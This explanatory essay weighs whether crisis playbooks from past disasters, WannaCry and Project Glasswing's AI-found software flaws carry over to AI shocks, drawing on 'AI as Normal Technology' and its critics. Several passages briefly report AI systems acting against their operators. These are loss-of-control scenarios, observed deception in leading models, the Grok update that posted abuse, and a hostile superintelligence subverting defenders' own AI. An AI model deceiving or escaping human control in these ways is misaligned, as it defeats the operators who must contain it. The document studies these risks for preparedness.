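# The case that past crisis lessons transfer well to most AI shocks

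## What the claim says and what a crisis playbook contains

An AI shock is a sudden harm or disruption in which an AI system is a main cause, a tool or a point of failure. Examples include a hospital losing an AI service it depends on and bank customers sending money to a cloned voice. Governments and firms already have plans for outages, cyberattacks, fraud waves and market crashes. Some researchers hold that the lessons of past crises transfer to most AI shocks, meaning that these shocks will resemble past crises closely enough for existing plans to work with modest changes. This view fits with *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. The paper argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads gradually and stays under human control.

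### How far the claim goes

The claim covers most AI shocks by number, not by severity. A planner who thinks that one rare catastrophe matters more than a thousand outages can accept the claim and still spend most of the budget preparing for the catastrophe.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers some early evidence on which AI shocks are exceptions to the claim. It covers scenarios for four severe threats: biological attacks that use AI, cyberattacks that use AI, concentration of power, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For each scenario, the team asked whether a competent government could field a given capability in time without special preparation. Existing institutions could supply several of the capabilities in the biological and cyber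 scenarios, but far fewer in the other two. The pilot is small (the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice), and the team treats the results as tentative. The team also deliberately chose severe scenarios, so the sample excludes ordinary outages and fraud waves, where the claim should be strongest.

The claim is also about plans and does not imply that governments are ready. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, judged that year that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident within one to three years. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 13 capabilities needed work ahead of the crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that schools, hospitals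 and power grids are under-defended and that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming. An unprepared government is therefore weak evidence against the claim. Stronger evidence would be a government that rehearsed a good plan and still failed because the steps did not fit the event.

"Modest changes" is the vaguest part of the claim. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests what it might mean. It proposes adapting existing incident-response practice to AI and specifying who does what. A firm that runs an AI system may have to disable a compromised connection or work with the model's provider, while a firm under attack may need guidance on detecting AI-enabled attacks and on when to call the police. These changes keep the old steps but add new contacts and technical instructions. A change is no longer modest if it requires a legal power, an institution or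 a technical means that does not yet exist.

### The steps of a playbook

A crisis playbook is a plan agreed in advance that sets out who detects, decides, acts and communicates in an emergency, and with what powers. Most playbooks follow the same steps: detect the problem, assign a lead, contain the harm, communicate, recover, and review what happened. In computer security, the standard form comes from a 2012 guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its phases are preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) maps its own steps onto these phases. The order of the steps therefore carries over even to loss of control, but that doesn't establish whether anyone knows how to carry out the containment step.

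Suppose a hospital uses an outside company's AI service to read emergency department head scans and move suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's list. At two in the morning, the service stops returning results. An alarm goes off after ten minutes without a result; otherwise, staff would notice only when a doctor rang to ask about a patient. The plan puts the duty operations manager in charge, so nobody has to argue about whether this is a computer problem or a clinical one. She cuts the link to the service to keep half-finished results out of patients' records. She goes back to an older rule of putting the patients with the worst symptoms first, and calls in a second radiologist from home. She sends the wards, the ambulance service and the supplier a message that a colleague drafted months earlier.

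The supplier restores the service at six, but the hospital does not reconnect immediately. Technicians first run fifty old scans with known answers through it, and a radiologist rereads every scan from the night. The review two weeks later finds a flaw in the plan. The manager was supposed to send patients to the neighbouring hospital if the backlog passed twenty scans, but that hospital buys from the same supplier and had the same problem.

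The fifty test scans are specific to AI, because a model can come back online and give wrong answers with no error message. Nearly everything else could have come from the hospital's plan for a failed computer network.

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and locked files at over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. Slow communication was a weak step in the response and added to the disruption. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Chatham House, recounts that some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. The spread stopped when an independent researcher outside the official response bought a domain name.

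### Why lessons might transfer

The best reason to expect transfer comes from the sociology of disasters. *A Perspective on Disaster Planning* (Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps, 1972) draws on field studies of more than 100 community disasters in the United States and separates two kinds of demand that a disaster places on a community. The first kind comes from the hazard itself and includes warning and rescuing people, treating the injured, housing the homeless, and restoring water and power. The second comes from the effort to respond, and the paper lists five such demands: communication, continuing assessment of the situation, mobilising people and materials, coordination, and control and authority. It calls the first kind "agent-generated", the agent being the flood or the tornado. Harrald (2007) uses "hazard generated", which avoids confusion with AI agents.

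Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, distinguishes the demands created by a hazard from those created by the response to it. He cites a large fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990, where researchers counted 346 organisations on site. Besides the need for water and firefighters created by the fire, the number of organisations created a need to find out who was there, who was doing what and who could make decisions. Quarantelli concludes that hazard demands vary with the event, whereas response demands "are common to all disasters" because the responders themselves produce them.

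The table sorts the hospital's night in this way and sets it beside a flood.

| Demand | Source | In a flood | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the damage | Hazard | Sandbags, evacuation | Cutting the link to the AI service |
| Restoring service | Hazard | Repairing water mains and power lines | Testing the model on known scans |
| Communication | Response | Reaching residents and rescue crews | Reaching wards, ambulances and the supplier |
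| Continuing assessment | Response | Which streets are under water now | How long the queue is and who cannot wait |
| Mobilisation | Response | Boats, crews, volunteers | A second radiologist |
| Control and authority | Response | Who may order an evacuation | Who may cut the link |

All-hazards planning rests on this distinction. Planners prepare the functions that most emergencies need, such as warning, command, communication and recovery, instead of writing one plan for each hazard. Quarantelli gives the example of warnings, where the same kind of message persuades people to leave whether the threat is a cyclone or a chemical spill. The general plan then includes special provisions, such as how to decontaminate an area after a radiation leak. The approach also suits people who distrust forecasts, because a plan built around functions depends less on guessing the next event correctly.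 Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that institutions will have to react nimbly to impacts nobody can foresee.

Plans for hazard demands may also carry over, but this isn't guaranteed. Quarantelli argues that a hazard's name matters less than how predictable it is, how fast it arrives, how much warning it gives, how long it lasts and how far it reaches. Explosions and earthquakes have little in common physically, but both usually strike before anyone can evacuate. Mengesha and colleagues similarly found in their pilot that scenarios within one threat class differed from each other about as much as the classes did. Labeling an event "cyber" is therefore not enough to determine which plan fits it.

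Preparations for one crisis can miss the most important feature of a closely related one. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations missed the defining feature of COVID-19, its spread by people without symptoms. This did so much harm because planners had counted on fever or cough to identify infected travellers at airports, according to Shostack and Dykstra (2024). Their paper, *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, applies lessons from COVID-19 to a much less similar crisis, a cyber emergency that forces a large group of people to change how they live or work for a month or more. The lessons it carries over are almost all about response functions, including the need for trustworthy statistics, with one agency as the hub, and for informal networks of experts. It leaves out the biology and warns that a cyber event may not come with the three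 months of notice the world had of COVID-19.

The disaster studies are a better guide to an accidental AI outage than to an attack. Dynes and colleagues wrote about floods and tornadoes, after which a town mostly pulls together, and said in a footnote that riots and other conflicts differ in important ways. Cyberattacks and fraud involve an opponent who can watch the response and adjust to it.

Quarantelli argued that disasters differ in kind from large accidents, because organisations in a disaster must work with strangers, give up some of their autonomy and accept different standards of performance. He held that catastrophes differ in kind from disasters too. So the research that supports transferring lessons from one hazard to another also gives reason to be wary of transferring them from small events to large ones. For example, coping with a one-hour AI outage every month does not teach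 a firm to cope with a week-long outage across a whole country.

Planners have been overconfident about transfer before. Dynes and colleagues complained that military planners treated their experience as "almost totally transferable" to civilian disasters and brought a fixation on control. All-hazards planning also has a mixed record. *The All Needs Approach to Emergency Response* (Donahue, Cunnion and colleagues, 2012) found that both all-hazards and scenario-based planning had fallen short in execution and left the communities they served dissatisfied.

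### Three lessons and four questions

Three lessons from past crises are mainly about what responding to a crisis requires, so even someone who expects AI shocks to be unprecedented might accept them.

One part of a crisis playbook is pre-authorised powers, which are legal or contractual powers, agreed before a crisis, to take a specified action when a specified condition is met. The manager's authority to cut the link is a small example. Chatham House recommends that governments have powers to demand data quickly and temporarily limit operations. These powers would start automatically under defined conditions and remain subject to courts and transparency rules.

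A crisis playbook also includes exercises, which are rehearsals of a crisis that participants either talk through (a tabletop exercise) or act out. A phone call to the neighbouring hospital during a rehearsal would have revealed the shared supplier. Dynes and colleagues thought that plans without rehearsals were unrealistic, but how much rehearsal improves the real response is an empirical question.

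The last is information-sharing, meaning arrangements for firms and governments to report incidents, threats and fixes to one another. It matters especially for AI because, as Chatham House points out, private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail.

All three have to be in place early. In the three crises that Chatham House examined (the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and COVID-19), emergencies sped up the use of existing mechanisms and rarely created new ones. The three may also achieve less than their wide usefulness suggests. Mengesha and colleagues counted the scenarios in which each capability helps without backfiring, and mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out near the top. But mobilising institutions stops the chain of harm in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system does so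 in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

Four questions put the claim to the test in any particular case:

- How did the harm arise and spread?
- Which known playbook was available?
- What worked?
- What did responders have to change, and what was missing?

How the harm spread shows what responders had to do and how much time they had. The playbook must have existed before the event, since almost any crisis looks manageable with a plan written afterwards. A missing phone number or an untested backup calls for a modest change to the playbook. If nobody had the legal authority or the technical means to halt a system, the case counts against transfer. If responders skipped a correct step in the playbook, they were not ready, but the claim does not cover readiness.

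## The argument from AI as a normal technology

Disaster research explains why responding to different crises involves similar work, but not why AI shocks should resemble past crises. The case for that resemblance comes largely from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor.

The essay covers the whole future of AI, and crises are a small part of it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it and leave out military AI. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduces the thesis to the causal claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that society can therefore step in at many points between a new capability and its effects.

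When applied to crises, the argument depends on four premises: adoption is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences, people and institutions keep control of the systems they adopt, harm occurs where defences already exist, and the people who run those defences can strengthen them.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products in workplaces. Economic effects come only with adoption, which happens at the pace at which people and organisations change. Factories gained little productivity from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line and reorganise the work.

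Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most still ran on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite the health software company Epic, whose tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but didn't help detect cases early.

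This premise appeals to crisis planners because it implies that organisations would meet their first AI failures while they could still work without the system, and could correct their plans before they came to depend on it.

Critics of the premise include the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon outstrips people. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most careful. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a hospital deciding to adopt it. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys lump risky uses with mundane ones. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion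 on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

Those figures are now old, and a newer assessment favours the critics. In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky judge that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, the premise is weakest in critical infrastructure, where planners need it most. But this undermines the transfer claim less than it seems to, because a power company that adopts AI carelessly will still be dealing with outages, though it will have more of them and less practice in handling them.

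### Human control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and they think people can limit how much power a capable system gets. Their methods come mostly from older fields of engineering. Auditors test a system before and during use. Monitors call in a person when the system behaves oddly. The rule of "least privilege" gives it access only to what its task requires, and automatic cut-offs stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon approve decisions without checking them.

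The containment step of a crisis playbook depends on this premise. In the invented hospital, the duty manager could cut the link to the AI service because the hospital had kept a way to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor think most organisations will keep similar controls, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth running. They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them, people would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with more responsibility.

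The obvious worry is that a system will behave well in tests and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they class it as an engineering problem. The AI Futures Project points to a less reassuring case. In July 2025, an untested update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly and put it back, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. The company could still switch the system off, as the premise requires, but it skipped the slow, careful proving in low-stakes settings that is supposed to come first.

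### The phishing example

The essay's main example shows the third premise most clearly. An attacker wants to get into a large company through one of its employees. He uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick out people who have posted personal details, write each of them a convincing email and exploit the accounts whose passwords they give away.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that none of these tasks is inherently malicious, which is true of the email but plainly not of the last task, using a stolen password. A model asked for a persuasive message has no way to distinguish a thief from a marketer, because the plan that connects the steps exists only in the attacker's code. A model strict enough to refuse the thief would also refuse the marketer. The developer could give the model much more information about its users to judge their intentions, but the developer would then hold private data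 worth stealing.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the main protection in downstream defences, which sit where the harm would land rather than inside the AI model. Against a phishing email, the company's mail filter scans for suspicious patterns, the employee's browser blocks the fake login page, the operating system prevents unauthorised access, and training makes the employee less likely to click at all. These defences work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the email, and security staff spent decades improving them against human attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some use in training models to refuse, mainly because it slows down casual offenders.

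"AI as Normal Technology" extends the pattern to hacking and bioweapons. It proposes strengthening existing programmes for finding software flaws to counter AI-assisted hacking, and strengthening the screening of people who order materials for bioweapons to counter AI-assisted attacks.

Phishing is a favourable example, because few kinds of crime already face so many layers of defence. Social media, which the essay also discusses, is a harder case. Companies use a form of AI to choose what people see, and critics blame it for many social ills. Researchers still dispute how much harm it does, and regulators have been slow to act. When people disagree about what caused the damage, it is hard to know where to put defences. This matters less for sudden shocks, which usually leave clearer traces than slow social change, but the third premise still needs checking case by case.

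### Resilience and the case against nonproliferation

The last premise is that people can improve these defences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because a company can search its own systems for flaws and fix them before anyone else finds them. They think policy can shift this offence-defence balance by giving defenders good tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor's general strategy is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who compare it with three other ways to govern a new technology: analysing risks in advance, taking precautions and holding companies liable afterwards. Resilience requires acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. It suits a technology whose dangers are hard to identify before people use it. They also want societies to prepare for events that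 have not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a company's model.

They sort the proposed measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Broad social resilience | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets |
| Groundwork for defences and policy | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government, international cooperation |
| Measures that help whatever AI becomes | Early-warning systems, defences against known risks, AI tools for defenders, compulsory reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers |
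| Measures that help if AI is a normal technology | More competition, open release of models, several regulators instead of one |

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different expectations of AI can accept everything except the last row. They call the other measures "no regret" policies because they would be worth having even if the normal-technology view proved wrong. The last row is a gamble because open release could make an uncontrollable AI harder to stop, though it also gives many more defenders access to good models. They recommend going ahead with it cautiously and being ready to change course.

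The opposite strategy is nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or bans on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor make the practical objection that these limits would not last, because the knowledge is widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licence. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and they estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by months. A few months could still help defenders prepare, so Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept testing models before release. To restrict access for longer, governments would need more and more control over what people may publish.

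They also object that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If a few companies supply everyone, one flaw exposes every customer at once, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The shared supplier in the hospital example was a milder case of the same problem.

The AI Futures Project doubts that wide distribution makes a crisis easier to manage. A government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money after an attack would find it easier to deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both sides have a point, because the effect of wide distribution depends on the shock. Having many suppliers helps in an outage, because customers can switch. But if a model turns out to be dangerous, it is much easier for a government to call three companies than to search a million computers for copies.

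### From resilience to crisis playbooks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience. The claim that existing crisis playbooks will mostly work goes further, and other people supply part of the argument for it. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to it when they remark in their essay that defences against AI misuse will often look like existing protections, "adapted and strengthened".

Commentators have stated the thesis more broadly. An article in Prospect magazine observes that neither electricity nor the internet required a complete overhaul of laws, economies and politics. The Ezra Klein Show released an interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, on 9 October 2026. According to its notes, the thesis is that AI resembles earlier technological upheavals so closely that society already has what the programme calls "a road map" for handling it.

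The inference leaves out the difference between a defence and a playbook. A mail filter runs continuously without supervision, while people turn to a playbook when the filter has failed. Evidence that filters still catch phishing emails written by AI is therefore weak evidence that a bank knows whom to call when ten thousand customers report the same fraud in an afternoon. The inference depends on the assumption that an organisation with good defences against a threat usually has a response plan for it as well. That is plausible for banks and large companies, but less so for a village school.

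The other gap is the size of the changes required. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), a post of 10 November announcing a new research organisation called STABL, says that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". It calls resilience the most neglected defence today and says it should become central. Some of the reform it proposes is meant to gain the benefits of AI, such as faster drug testing, so the post does not contradict the idea that emergency plans need only modest changes. Still, people who think existing arrangements are mostly adequate cannot count Kapoor and Narayanan as straightforward allies.

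### Concessions and Thompson's objection

In the May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers do not have to wait for slow adoption. A hospital needs years to choose, test and install an AI system, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. The argument therefore cannot rely on its first premise, slow adoption, wherever there is an opponent. For fraud and cyberattacks, it rests mainly on existing defences and on how fast people can improve them.

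Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a rough transition. In the early years of internet worms and viruses, attackers had the advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline. Defenders caught up, and later adapted to automated bug-finding tools without extraordinary government action. They accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that earlier government help with security might have reduced the harm last time.

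Third, they concede that governments have a poor record on resilience, which they attribute partly to the cooperation it requires. Legislators have to find the money, agencies have to work together, and warnings have to reach thousands of schools and small utilities. By contrast, a president can act alone to restrict an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments that don't invest in resilience to end up with harsher and less effective restrictions.

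Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises the original essay and finds that the economic evidence so far fits it, with ordinary growth and US unemployment under 5%. He also counts early safety chaos and arms races between attack and defence as normal for a new technology. But he disagrees with the essay about AI's dangers. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his objection, AI develops abilities that even its makers did not foresee and could quickly become dangerous in many new fields, which justifies extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from releasing some models.

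One can consistently accept the economic half of the thesis and reject the half about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that the two sets of arguments barely overlap.

Most of the reply in "AI as Normal Technology" concerns the drawbacks of extraordinary measures, which the paper defines partly by whether a government restricts people before any harm has appeared. On unforeseen dangers, the paper argues that resilience helps wherever a risk comes from. A bioterrorist who gets advice from AI must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skill, and better screening can stop the attack at those stages.

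That works for dangers with known stages but is less convincing for a danger nobody has thought of, because a filter has to be designed to detect something specific. The response functions that disaster researchers identified, such as communication and clear authority, would still carry over to an unknown hazard. Thompson's objection therefore weakens the claim that defences already exist where harm will occur, but leaves most of the case for general emergency planning intact.

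### Self-improvement

*AI 2027* disagrees on a more basic point. It forecasts that AI will become good enough at AI research to improve itself, with each model building a better one. In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that this was 2 to 10 years away. It thinks the resulting systems would be able to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible.

Critics argue that the phishing example fails if the attacker is a hostile superintelligence. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password protects you only from the second group. Ordinary security assumes that your own spam filter is not working against you, that your enemy will spend less than a state would, and that criminals cannot evade the law forever. A hostile superintelligence would violate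 all three assumptions. If the defenders' own AI had also turned against them, adding more of it would not help. The critics therefore put much more weight on making AI systems trustworthy in the first place, as spy agencies do with their staff.

They also reject Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for setting such dangers aside. The 2025 essay treats catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, as a "speculative" risk, meaning one whose true level may be zero. The critics argue that uncertainty about a danger does not justify acting as if it were absent. They point to early March 2020, when some commentators thought a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about because it had not yet happened.

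Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that the main limits on AI are outside the technology itself. A system that can redesign itself could still have to wait for a clinical trial, a regulator or a customer. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

That admission has since become more prominent. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) presents the framework as correct "unless and until" a break such as self-improvement occurs, though he adds that he is not very worried about such a break. In the November announcement, Kapoor and colleagues put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on their research agenda. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. The announcement also reports rapid progress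 on tasks whose results are easy to check, so these 2026 test results cannot rule out a quick change.

Forecasts still differ widely. Thompson cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who estimates a 60% chance that self-improvement arrives by 2028. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Even at 20%, anyone who relies on playbooks from past crises should expect them to work for a limited time and decide in advance what would make them obsolete.

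The two camps disagree less about the shocks expected before then than the titles of their papers suggest. The AI Futures Project grants that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies".

### What both camps endorse

In November 2025, both groups signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft after a workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

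The signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", by which they mean systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if such systems appeared and came into use within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. The signatories from *AI 2027* add in a footnote that normality might end somewhat earlier. This agreement gives the transfer claim support from both camps, but only for as long as AI remains a normal technology.

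They also agree on policy. Nobody knows how to make AI reliably do what people intend, so operators should treat every system as possibly misaligned and should not let current systems run critical infrastructure on their own. Developers should be open about their safety measures and accept independent audits. Governments need enough technical expertise to follow the industry and to coordinate the defences that people outside the AI companies have to put in place.

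The joint text does not mention emergency powers or exercises, and it covers information-sharing only in part. The signatories want the public to learn quickly about safety incidents, test results and new capabilities at AI companies, and want stronger protection for whistleblowers. They do not discuss how a hospital, a bank or a rival developer would report a threat, or who would send them the fix.

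## Software flaws and cyberattacks found or run by AI

Cybersecurity has one of the most detailed crisis playbooks of any field. Researchers and software makers spent decades working out how to respond when someone finds a flaw that an attacker could use. Since 2025, they have had to apply the same procedures to flaws that AI finds and attacks that AI largely carries out.

### How the existing playbook works

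Suppose a researcher finds that a popular program lets strangers read its users' files. She reports the flaw privately to the program's maker. The maker reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, then writes and releases a patch to fix it, which users install. Most such flaws also receive a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that people can identify them unambiguously. If attackers strike anyway, response teams at companies and national agencies share signs to look for, such as the internet addresses the attackers used.

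Security specialists call the private part of this routine coordinated disclosure. Secrecy protects users until a patch exists, and a deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention, in which finders publish the details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

The routine assumes that attackers probably won't find the same flaw during the waiting period, and that the people who write and install patches can keep up with the people who find flaws.

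### WannaCry

The WannaCry attack of 2017 exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. By most accounts, the US National Security Agency had found the flaw and kept it for its own use instead of reporting it, then lost control of the tool it had built. Microsoft released a patch in March. An anonymous group published the tool in April, and WannaCry began to spread on 12 May, 59 days after the patch.

Britain's National Audit Office investigated the damage to English hospitals later that year. The health service's technology body had sent alerts in March and April telling hospitals to install the patch. The infected organisations either had not installed it or were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it with local hospitals, so it was unclear at first who should lead. Some staff lost their email and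 coordinated over WhatsApp on their own phones. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

WannaCry is evidence of poor readiness, not of a bad plan, because the NSA skipped the plan's first step and the hospitals skipped its last. Its lessons were to install patches promptly, replace or isolate machines too old to patch, and rehearse with the people who will have to respond. In 2017, hospitals had almost two months to install the patch before the attack.

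### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

In April 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The company decided not to release it to the public because no AI company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Microsoft has given defenders a similar head start since 2008 by sharing details of flaws with selected security companies shortly before it publishes the patches.

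In the project's first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

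Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse their code, and volunteers often maintain it. Checking, reporting and fixing the flaws soon fell behind finding them. Before a report goes out, someone usually has to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check that no fix exists and write an explanation for the maintainers. Many maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By 22 May, the company had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

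Several outsiders have tracked the repairs since then. A mailing-list post hosted by Openwall (2026) copied Anthropic's public tally in May. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's ledger of reported flaws twice, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the latest figures, which come from Anthropic itself.

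| Date in 2026 | Source | Flaws counted | Confirmed fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Openwall | 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 | 6% |
| 8 September | Garrity | 2,736 in Anthropic's ledger | 202 | 7% |
| 9 November | VulnCheck | 7,349 made public | 217 | 3% |
| 30 November | EconoTimes | 5,087 across 680 projects | 629 | 12% |

The rows measure slightly different things, and Anthropic's own records don't match. In September, its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its ledger showed 202. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company had withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Even by the most favourable count, about seven in eight flaws have no confirmed fix. In May, Anthropic could fairly point out that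 the 90-day period had barely begun, but by November that no longer explained the delay for flaws it had reported in the spring.

The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck knew of only two catalogued flaws reported by Anthropic that attackers had used.

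Repairs also go much faster where a company pays people to make them. Customers of Anthropic's commercial security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, which the company thinks was mainly because they were fixing their own code. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux kernel developers, many of them paid, patched more than a thousand flaws in their open-source project in a single month. The volume of reports has therefore overwhelmed volunteers more than the software industry as a whole.

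AI also weakens the assumption that a secret flaw will stay secret. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had evidently noticed them first. An attacker could do the same. Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027. It has also begun sending unreviewed AI reports to open-source projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Both are modest changes to the playbook, but they put more pressure on maintainers, who are already the bottleneck. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the new scheme.

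The head start is short. Anyone can download and run open models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found that they trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in 2026. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the newer gap at about four months on separate tasks and seven on a simulated network attack. That is enough time for Mozilla to do a great deal, but probably not for a hospital that failed to install one patch in two months.

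### Weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic's researchers also used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish openly, as cryptographers normally do.

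More serious findings became public on 2 December, when three US federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the discoveries were theirs. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies promptly alerted the government and discussed with officials how much to make public and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or name the affected algorithms. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

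The first step of the playbook therefore worked better than in 2017, when a government agency found the flaw and kept quiet. The repair is harder because no single maker can patch a mathematical method, so everyone who uses it has to replace it. There is a playbook for such replacements too. In 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began discouraging the use of SHA-1, a method for checking that data has not changed, and later told users to stop using it by the end of 2030.

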